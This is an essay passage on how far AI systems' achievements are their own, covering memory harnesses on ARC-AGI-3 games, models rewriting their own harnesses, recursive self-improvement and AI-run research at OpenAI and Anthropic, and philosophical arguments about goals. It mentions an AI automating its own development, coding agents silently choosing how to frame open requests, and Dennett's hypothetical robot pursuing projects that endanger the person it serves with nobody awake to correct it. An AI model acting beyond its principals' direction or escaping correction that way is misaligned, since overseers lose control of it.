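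Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, investigated which kind of memory matters. In one experiment, a small OpenAI model had to use a fact it had seen much earlier, which the harness had since deleted. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, about what guessing would achieve. Deleting information therefore does the most damage when the model has seen it only once or has had to work it out, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out nearly everything.

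He then changed the Foundation's harness one part at a time and ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The Standard harness averaged 9 points out of 100. Summarising old moves instead of deleting them raised this to 63, and the full adapter reached 72. But when he kept the summaries and removed the invitation to take notes, the average fell to 36.

These figures are rough. Lencevicius chose games on which the adapter was known to help, and counted one run of each set-up per game. Two runs of the same set-up on the same game scored 58 and 18. The results suggest that summaries and notes can provide much of the adapter's benefit, but they do not reliably show how much each part contributes.

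### A crutch or part of the system?

One could argue that the adapter compensates for a weakness in the model, because engineers designed it and deciding what to remember is part of intelligence. Under the Standard harness, the model is told that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a clever enough model could write down everything it needs. Astra partly did this by inventing a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. The Foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and on this view the 37 points Astra missed reflect a real weakness.

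But the human testers, who had no notepad, kept their memories from one move to the next. When a model's reasoning is removed after each move, the model loses its plan and has only the record of past moves and any notes it wrote, so the test partly measures its note-taking.

The Foundation also expects the best ideas from harnesses to move inside companies' products. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which researchers got GPT-3 to write out intermediate steps. The Foundation says this began as an outside harness and that OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. If only the model itself counted, a company could have the same software counted as intelligence instead of outside help by moving it onto its own servers.

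A better test is whether people have to change the software when the task changes. They would have to rewrite a harness that contains a maze-solver, but the adapter stays the same from game to game, and OpenAI uses the same features for office work and programming. The adapter should therefore count as part of the system, much as a person's memory is part of her. A system that learns a new game with it has adapted independently.

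The credit then belongs to the model and its memory software together. Engineers built both the software and the network, and neither came with the rules of the games. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the system can adapt independently, at least in small games with fixed rules. The main remaining doubt is how much OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

### Can a model build its own harness?

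Lehmann and Vahdati asked each model, instead of engineers, to write the complete harness through which it would then play. The model started with a nearly empty project, a description of the interface and a general coding tool. The instructions did not suggest a strategy, a type of memory or a way of representing the screen.

The harness first had to pass a basic check that it could run and interact with two of the games. If the harness failed, the model received the error report and could repair the code up to ten times. The working harness then played five development games. The model received its own code, the record of play, the scores and the costs, and could revise anything. It did this twice, without human edits or advice.

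Lehmann and Vahdati tested the original harness and both revisions on 20 other public games, the held-out games, whose results the model never saw. They used seven models, two at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran the process three times for each of the nine set-ups. This gave 27 lineages, each a harness and its two revisions.

The first harnesses scored between 0 and 97 points on the held-out games, averaging 24.5. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a useful gain. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse, though many of the changes were small.

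The averages for some of the models show how uneven the results were:

| Model and reasoning effort | First harness | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 |

Every revision the models made addressed at least one problem that had appeared in the development games, and every revised harness passed its checks. But fixing a visible problem can damage something that was working.

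In one lineage, Sol replaced a chain of calls with separate calls and a limited memory. This cut the cost from about $31 to $7 a game, but the held-out score fell from 44 to 22. The models had been told to aim mainly for a high score while using computing economically, and Sol's change achieved only the economy. In another lineage, its changes to memory, observations and the limits on its actions raised the score from 29 to 54.

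The models could have left a harness unchanged, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that using whichever version scored best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain from 2.80 points to 4.53, and only five lineages would have got worse. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but a model could easily apply it by itself.

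Harnesses that people helped to develop have done far better. Tycho, a harness Lehmann and Vahdati built with a colleague, scored 100 on every public game using Opus 5 at its extra-high setting. Opus 5's own harnesses averaged 40 on the 20 held-out games at the same setting. Others have reported 100 on the public games with VISTA, a harness that works from images of the screen, and with a system from Nvidia.

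This comparison makes human engineers look better than it should, because Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing their final version. Tycho also consulted its model about 600 to 1,060 times per game, whereas Opus 5's own harnesses did so 14 to 18 times and relied mostly on code written in advance. Opus 5 itself chose this approach, which is poorly suited to games whose rules nobody knows beforehand. Still, Lehmann and Vahdati acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of human guidance from these other differences.

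Astra, the strongest model, needed much less help. Its final harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the held-out games. Astra had already scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with only general memory software, so a specialised harness could add little.

The study is too small to show that models cannot improve their harnesses. With 27 lineages, it could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more. Most versions played each game once, and scores typically varied by about four points across ten runs of one unchanged harness. Two revisions are also very few compared with the 20 to 40 rounds after which RRSI, another project cited by Lehmann and Vahdati, reported gains on new tasks. RRSI limited the size of each edit and had rules for rejecting bad ones, but people had written those rules.

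### Adapting within a game

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, obtained a similar result on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. They let three models revise a harness using 45 of the tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. They concluded that the revisions had mostly captured shortcuts for particular tasks.

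The model got much better results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could change its harness (the software around it) while playing and the evaluation used the same game. The experiment started from VISTA with its note-taking switched off. In a second version, the model could write notes for itself, and in a third it could also write tools and other instructions. Each attempt was limited to 2,000 actions.

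| What the model could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, tools and other instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

In one game, Terra with notes alone finished one of the six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one for comparing symbols on the screen and finished all six levels in 256 actions. But in another game, Opus scored 18.5 with the fixed harness and only 3.6 with the full set of options.

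Nearly half of Opus's average gain came from notes, so some of the improvement came from having a memory. People had also built VISTA and decided which parts of it the model could change. But they had not written the tools, and could not have written them in advance for a game they knew nothing about.

These results are compatible with Lehmann and Vahdati's, because the tasks differ. A tool written during a game only has to work in that game, and the model soon gets feedback on whether it does, whereas a revision based on five games has to work in 20 unseen games. A system that can only write tools during a game can still cope with unfamiliar tasks, which is all that independence in adaptation requires. Making revisions that work in unseen games is closer to independence in development.

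Astra made tools of this kind when the Foundation gave it a place to run code. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then wrote one for combat and another for predicting where patrols would move, although nobody had told it that there would be patrols. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

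## Can AI systems take over their own development?

Astra wrote its own tools for the maze game, but OpenAI's engineers wrote the procedure that trained Astra. People who credit a system's intelligence to its designers can always point to human work of this kind. Their argument would be much harder to make if models did the designers' work too. Suppose one model chose the training problems and learning method for its successor, and the successor became excellent at chemistry. The engineers who built the first model would deserve some credit for that skill, but perhaps no more than the person who taught a chess champion's teacher deserves for the champion's games.

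AI systems would fully take over their own development if they could design and build their successors without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have achieved it. But researchers have handed over several parts of the work, and one can look at what people still decided in each.

### Setting its own exercises

Reasoning models normally practise on problems that people have collected. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that invents its own. All the problems concern short Python programs, and there are three kinds. If the program doubles a number and adds one, they look like this:

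- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, work out the output, which is 7.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given pairs such as 3 and 7, or 5 and 11, write the program.

The model takes two roles in turn. As proposer, it looks at a few earlier problems and writes a new one. The computer runs the problem's program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden operations or gives different answers on different runs. Otherwise, the program's output becomes the answer key. As solver, the same model tries the problem, and the computer marks the attempt. Reinforcement learning trains the model in both roles by adjusting its weights.

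The proposer's reward for a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. A problem the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.75, one it gets right in six gives 0.25, and one it always gets right gives zero. The proposer learns to set problems that are hard but possible.

A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code trained on a stock of problems that began with a single program, which returns whatever it is given. Training raised the model's average on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics scores rose most, by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. It slightly outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

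This removes one human contribution to reasoning models. Wei complained that somebody has to write the answer key, but here running the program produces it. The "zero data" in the full title refers only to this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. People also chose Python, the three kinds of problem, the reward formula and the computing budget. The model's growing skill at setting problems mattered less than one might expect, since the average fell by just 1.4 points when the researchers trained only the solver.

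Like training with Lean, the method works only where a computer can check the answer.

### Discovering the rule for learning

Engineers normally also choose the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes to the weights. Researchers have spent decades designing such rules for reinforcement learning. A typical rule has the program predict how much reward it will eventually get, then shifts the prediction towards what happened. People chose future reward as the quantity to predict and decided how to calculate the correction.

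In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind left most of those decisions to a machine. Their game-playing agents produce probabilities for the possible moves, as usual, along with extra lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, receives a record of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for the move probabilities and the extra numbers. The agent then adjusts towards them, so the meta-network's weights contain the learning rule.

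To find a good rule, the researchers repeated four steps:

1. A population of agents plays many different games, and each learns by the current rule.
2. The researchers' program measures how much reward the agents collect after a series of updates.
3. It works backwards through those updates to calculate which small change to the meta-network would have made the agents learn to collect more.
4. It makes that change, and the agents go on learning by the new rule.

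Ashby's machine had to try random changes and keep the ones that worked. This one calculates which direction to change the rule in, which is much faster.

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on these games, higher than rules designed by people. This score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player scores 1. More importantly, Disco57 also worked in games that weren't used to discover it, including the very complicated NetHack. This matters more because a rule could do well on Atari just by being suited to Atari games. Another rule, Disco103, was discovered using a wider variety of games and did better still.

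Oh and colleagues then examined what the unexplained numbers had come to represent. Some predicted large rewards and others predicted how uncertain the agent would soon be about which move to make, although nobody had told the system to predict either.

People still chose the games, the two networks and the objective of collecting as much reward as possible. They also limited what the search could find. It could discover any rule the meta-network could express as a set of targets, but not AlphaZero's tree search, which can't be expressed that way. The system also did not improve the four steps by which it improved the rule. It still has some independence in its development, because the designers now design the search for a learning rule instead of the rule itself, and they no longer need to know what a good learning rule looks like.

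### What the companies measure

Building a leading model takes much more than a learning rule. Somebody has to decide what to try, write the code, find out why a training run crashed and judge the result. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of this work their models do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff put in. Running time is a poor measure of work, since an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as many hours as one that succeeds. Attendance at the office hours that several teams held for researchers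 with broken experiments may be more informative. It fell, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI also found that, over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

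Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At level 3, an engineer directs the investigation and Claude does large parts of it. At level 4, which counts as leading, the engineer asks Claude to find and fix the fault, then supervises. At level 5, Claude would notice the problem, decide what to do, and test and install the repair without the engineer.

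No part of the work had reached level 5. The share at level 4 rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Globaia, a website that charts the progress of AI. Anthropic had divided the work into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate them from internal records, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. To check the ratings, Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff. Claude and a staff member agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

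That check makes it unlikely that Claude was simply biased in its own favor. It also shows that the levels are vague, and it cannot rule out that Anthropic's employees have the same optimistic view of their product.

"Intern" and "leads" are the kind of names McDermott warned about, although both companies define them. The definitions describe how the work is divided, but doing 26% of the work doesn't mean earning 26% of the credit, because an hour spent choosing the right experiment may matter more than a hundred hours spent running it. Epoch AI's map of the job, which Globaia reproduces, shows AI already leading in writing code and launching runs, but only helping people think when they choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what to release.

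Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made the same distinction in June, saying that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind in choosing goals. It compares these abilities to the stages of an engineer's career. A new engineer repairs a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why the network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next.

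### Whose discovery?

Credit is especially hard to divide when a model works with people who already know part of the answer. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported a less flattering account from a research group in Copenhagen, which said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

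Both accounts could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from having the central idea to tidying up an analysis. Establishing Claude's share would take more evidence than an announcement and a complaint. It would take a record of what the group had told Claude and when, to show what in Claude's answer was new. Weil's mistake about the Erdős problems came to light because the solutions were in the published literature, but outsiders cannot check for findings that a group has not yet published.

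Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a design that avoids this problem. They gave agents the central questions, but not the findings, of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers. Because they had worked on the questions for months, they were harder to impress than ordinary conference reviewers, who disagree so much that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

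One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, web access and five days, later extended to six.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

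The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in their harness, which the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Their first ideas were good too, and resembled the authors' early approaches. The trouble began when an idea failed its first test. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 left. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", since the agent had tried only a few signals.

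AI reviewers also criticised the agents' drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

If these reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them as a verifier and train models to satisfy them, much as they have done with mathematics. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may simply reject everything.

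Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. The new agent used a better dataset, but it spent money too quickly instead of too slowly, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It made no original contribution either. The researchers separately asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the first agents' harness, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, rather like the models that revised their own game-playing software.

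Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own solutions. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team did not give people the same questions and six days, so it is unclear how well a good researcher would have done. The study also came before Astra, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model.

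The results still agree with what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own models. Their researchers mostly give agents well-specified tasks and choose the direction themselves, and the agents in this study failed when they had to choose a new direction. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of AI development requires choosing new directions. Much of it may consist of raising a score that a computer can measure, which agents already do well.

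### Is development getting faster?

If AI does so much of the work, new models should arrive faster or improve more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November 2026, it reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

The best evidence on whether AI progress has sped up is a combined score over many benchmarks. Globaia reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate also allows for other sources of uncertainty, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

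METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. Researchers were mostly using the models as assistants. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although it heard of some "signs of life".

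The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much larger estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such effects. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at judging their effect.

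Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving less than twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project twelvefold, but the other half, waiting for experiments and deciding what they mean, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 50 days plus about 4.

There are several reasons to doubt the doubling itself. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which could be because Anthropic had been catching up or because other companies had tuned their earlier models to these tests. The estimate also relies on models Anthropic has not released. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes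 that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and make the risks worse. He also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but people still have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see.

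### Does each improvement lead to the next?

Development can speed up without being able to run by itself. The economics depend on how much each improvement leads to further improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and the paper multiplies the elasticities around each feedback loop.

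Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a 1% better model makes researchers 0.8% more productive, and 1% more research productivity makes the next model 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1% returns as 0.4%, then as 0.16%, and so on. The total comes to

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67%.

The loop makes the original gain two-thirds larger and then fades. If the product were 1.2, each round would produce a larger gain than the one before, and the gains would keep growing until something else limited them.

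In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. This is compatible with the finding in METR's later report on Anthropic, which Cunningham also co-wrote, because in the simple arithmetic above, a product of 0.5 would eventually double every gain but increase it no further.

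They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. Models might become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. Such a loop could speed up while producing little that anyone wants, and people would have to notice this and choose better benchmarks. This would resemble Voss and Jovanović's Narrow AI Trap, except that models would do the work instead of programmers.

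*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two factors that could weaken or slow the feedback: further improvements become harder to find as models get better, and each improvement takes time to put into use. A model may suggest a better training method in an afternoon, but the company has to test it, find the computing power and train a new model before the improvement can help with research. A long delay slows the process even if the feedback is strong. Some of the gain may also be lost in this process, for example if agents produce more ideas than the company can test.

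METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and was not confident in the conclusion.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added METR's finding to its own forecasting model. All six forecasters who worked on the update now expect an AI that can do all of a company's coding and match the judgement of the best human researchers to arrive during 2027. Three months earlier, each of them had put the chance of the pace METR found below 4%. They call the new analysis highly preliminary.

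Globaia reports that the data fit both a single jump in the pace of progress and the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If it was a single jump, the pace should level off over the coming months, and if it stays at double, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If it was the start of a loop, the pace should keep rising even when computing power grows no faster than before, and the AI Futures model projects four to five years' worth of progress in 2027.

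## Does intelligence require goals of one's own?

Even a model that did all of a company's research would be working towards somebody else's idea of a better model. People decided that checkmate would count as winning for AlphaZero, and Bloom chose the conjectures that Astra settled. Some philosophers think the fact that people set these systems' goals matters more than everything the systems can do. In their view, a system that succeeds only by standards people set has no intelligence of its own, however far it outperforms those people.

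The philosopher Edward Feser argues that a computer has no intelligence of its own. In a blog post that the website Mind Matters (2019) quotes, he writes that "the intelligence is all in the designers and users of the computer." His example is a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, like the one MIT students built to play noughts and crosses. Without the designers' intentions, he says, it is just sticks moving around, and an electronic computer is likewise just electric currents. Voss and Jovanović would credit a machine with internal intelligence if it learned and adapted by itself, but Feser would not, because on his argument such a machine would still be only moving parts or currents.

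### What depends on an observer

Searle worked out the argument behind this view. He distinguished intrinsic features, which things have regardless of what anyone thinks, from observer-relative ones. A banknote's mass is intrinsic, but the note is money only because people treat it as money. A woman who adds 2 and 2 in her head is adding even if nobody is watching. Searle thought a pocket calculator just goes through electrical states, which count as addition only because people interpret them that way.

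Searle's example of the man in the locked room was meant to show that handling symbols is not enough for understanding them. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he added that nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. Five volts in a wire can stand for 1, 0 or nothing. Whether something is running a program therefore also depends on how an observer interprets it. Searle thought the molecules in the wall behind him were probably moving in some pattern that matched the word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition the wall was running WordStar. He concluded that running a program cannot be what gives a machine a mind, since it already requires somebody with a mind to interpret it.

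The obvious reply is that pressing a key would not make the wall do what WordStar does. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall but, as Preston explains, thought this would not solve the deeper problem that symbols depend on an observer.

Searle may be right about symbols, but much of what a machine does doesn't depend on interpretation. A driverless car that brakes for a child has stopped, whether or not anyone reads its voltages as numbers. Searle had granted, for the sake of argument, that computers might do everything people predicted, but he did not always keep to that position. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes a 2014 passage in which Searle dismissed the danger of superintelligent computers rising up by themselves, because they have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy,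 and no agency". His conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine without motives in Searle's sense could still do everything that a machine with motives would do.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a related case against language models. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random draw usually settles which one it writes. If "yes" gets 60% and "no" gets 40%, and the draw produces "no", Keshet would deny that the model chose anything. He is right that adding randomness does not add choice. But he is asking what moral responsibility requires, and a system might be very good at solving problems without being responsible for anything.

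### Something at stake

Enactivists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They are philosophers and cognitive scientists who think that having a mind begins with what an organism does to stay alive. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this view to AI in a 2009 article, "Enactive Artificial Intelligence".

Some researchers had hoped that a program with a body and sensors would have goals of its own. Froese and Ziemke thought a body and sensors were not enough, because nothing that happens to a robot matters to the robot. If a robot vacuum cleaner fails to find its charger, it stops, but it works as well as ever when somebody plugs it in a month later. A bacterium dies if it cannot keep rebuilding itself from materials around it. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whatever any observer thinks, so the bacterium has a stake in finding it.

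On one view, a system can have goals of its own only if it produces and maintains itself and changes its behaviour when its survival is at risk. A candle flame maintains itself for a while but does not respond when the wax runs low. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets both requirements.

An experiment by another enactivist, Ezequiel Di Paolo, shows how close a machine can come without meeting them. In 2000 he simulated a robot that steered towards lights. Its neural network, based on an idea of Ashby's, changed its connections whenever a neuron's activity left a set range. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robot at first turned away from the lights, but its connections went on changing until it approached the lights again. It adapted without any previous experience of swapped sensors, but the only thing it was keeping within bounds was a number that Di Paolo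 had chosen, and leaving those bounds would not have harmed it.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in "Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry" that an organism has goals of its own because it makes itself, while any AI "agent" has only a target that someone outside it supplied. He adds that an organism's software, unlike a computer's, cannot be separated from its hardware. He also argues that organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are badly defined, while algorithms live in a "small world" where people have defined every problem in advance. He concludes that algorithms can mimic agency but not have it.

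Jaeger's point about small worlds fits AlphaZero much better than it fits current language models, because people constantly ask language models vague questions. His point about targets applies to both, because people chose what each system's training would reward.

### The sleeper's robot

Dennett accepted that a machine's purposes come from its designers but denied that this makes the purposes less real. His main argument, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century.

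The only way to live that long is to sleep in a capsule that needs power and protection for four hundred years. The sleeper could put the capsule in a well-supplied building, but somebody might want to build a road there, and the building could not move. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a large robot that can move, look for energy and avoid danger.

The sleeper will not be awake to give instructions and cannot foresee what the robot will meet, so the robot must be able to make and revise its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also meet robots that are protecting other sleepers and competing for the same fuel. It will then have to decide which of them to cooperate with and which to distrust. Although all its purposes derive from the sleeper's wish to survive, it might come to pursue projects that put the sleeper at risk, because nobody is awake to correct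 it.

Someone who agrees with Searle will say that the robot only behaves as if it had purposes, and that the real purpose belongs to the sleeper. Dennett answers that humans are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot see or plan, but those that happened to build bodies good at seeing and planning left more copies. Human hunger, fear and curiosity come from this process, much as the robot's caution comes from the sleeper. If derived purposes are not real, then people have no real purposes either. But people plainly do have real purposes, so derived purposes can be real. People can even act against the process that produced their purposes, for instance by using contraception.

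Searle would reject the comparison, because natural selection has no purposes. In his view, even the claim that the heart is for pumping blood is observer-relative, since it depends on our valuing survival. Human purposes would then have no earlier purpose to derive from.

Dennett agreed that natural selection has no mind, and this helps his argument. If a process without purposes can produce real ones, then the nature of the source does not settle whether the purposes are real. It would be strange if the robot's purposes were less real only because somebody built it deliberately.

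Dennett's story does not show that any actual machine has purposes of its own. His robot has to keep itself running for centuries among rivals, which is far more than AlphaZero has ever had to do. The robot also comes quite close to meeting Froese and Ziemke's requirements, since it has to look after itself, though it does not make itself.

### Parents and engineers

People also get goals from other people. Suppose a girl's parents make her practise the piano every day from the age of four. At thirty she still plays for hours, though no one has made her for years. Her parents gave her this goal, but most people would say it is now her own. She can ask whether it was worth the trouble, change what she means by playing well, or give up the piano for the cello.

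In 2020 Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argued that all desires begin with some outside influence. They used a standard model on which, as *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* summarises it, agents act in ways they believe will bring about their desires. An agent can gain beliefs by learning, but a new desire has to come from either an existing desire or an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. They concluded that AlphaZero could not turn itself into an agent with goals in many areas of life, though people could build one. If they are right about desires, nobody chose their first ones. What makes a goal one's own must then be what one can do with it afterwards, such as give it up for a different pursuit, which AlphaZero cannot do with chess.

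Enactivists answer that both comparisons involve beings that already have interests of their own. Natural selection can only work on organisms that already keep themselves alive, so it cannot be what first gave them something to lose. A bacterium that formed by chance, with no ancestors, would still benefit from sugar. Parents likewise redirect the wants of a child who already wants food, warmth and company, whereas an engineer who rewards a network starts with something that has no wants.

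This is a real difference between children and networks, but it explains only some human goals. Proving Goldbach's conjecture doesn't help anyone stay alive, and a hunger striker's goal may kill him. Some enactivists reply that habits and ways of life can also maintain themselves, as when smoking creates the craving that keeps a smoker smoking. This could explain the hunger striker's goal, since his political commitments may be self-sustaining in the same way. But it would also allow software to have goals of its own, since a program could presumably have self-sustaining habits without being alive.

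### Who frames the problem?

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) offer a testable version of the distinction. They argue that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished answer is only a trace of it. They call two systems "weakly equivalent" if the systems give the same answers, and "strongly equivalent" if their processes also match on seven features, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips.

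They illustrate weak equivalence with Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models built for those experiments. But it often still outperforms those models when testers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it doesn't seem to use their meaning.

The seven features include trying and revising solutions, coping with uncertainty and responding to the material. Framing, the feature most relevant to goals, means deciding what the problem is and whether it is worth solving. Richardson and colleagues assessed nine kinds of AI agent, including coding agents and systems for automating research, and found that none frames the problem it is solving. When a request leaves the framing open, coding agents mostly assume one without mentioning the choice.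 Research systems propose and rank hypotheses, which resembles framing, but a person gives them the objective and the criteria do not change. Richardson and colleagues based their assessment on published work and their own judgement of it.

They also apply their standard somewhat unevenly. They see framing in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site because natural selection has defined what a good site is, even though no bee chose that criterion. If such a criterion counts as framing for the swarm, it is hard to see why one that comes from training should not count for a machine.

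They propose four audits, which testers could give to both people and machines. An invented problem shows how these might work. Apples cost 40p and pears cost 50p. Tom spends £3.60 on fruit, so how many apples did he buy? He could have bought nine apples, or four apples and four pears, though the question sounds as if it has only one answer.

| Audit | What the tester does | What the tester looks for |
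|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | Asks the question as it stands | The solver notices that there are two answers |
| Change midway | Adds that Tom bought both kinds of fruit | The solver drops the answer "nine" |
| Challenge | Objects that four of each would cost £3.50 | The solver checks the sum and stands by it, instead of giving in |
| Return | Sets a similar problem in a later session, after removing any saved notes | The solver checks for a second answer from the start |

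The first three seem fair to a machine. The fourth is harder on a language model, because removing its notes is more like giving a person amnesia than taking away her notebook. Richardson and colleagues reasonably ask whether experience has changed how the solver thinks, but a model with fixed weights will fail almost by definition.

They have not yet reported results from the audits. A system could also pass all four while working only on problems that people gave it, so the audits test whether it can identify what is wrong with a question but not whether it would ever ask one unprompted.

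### The oracle

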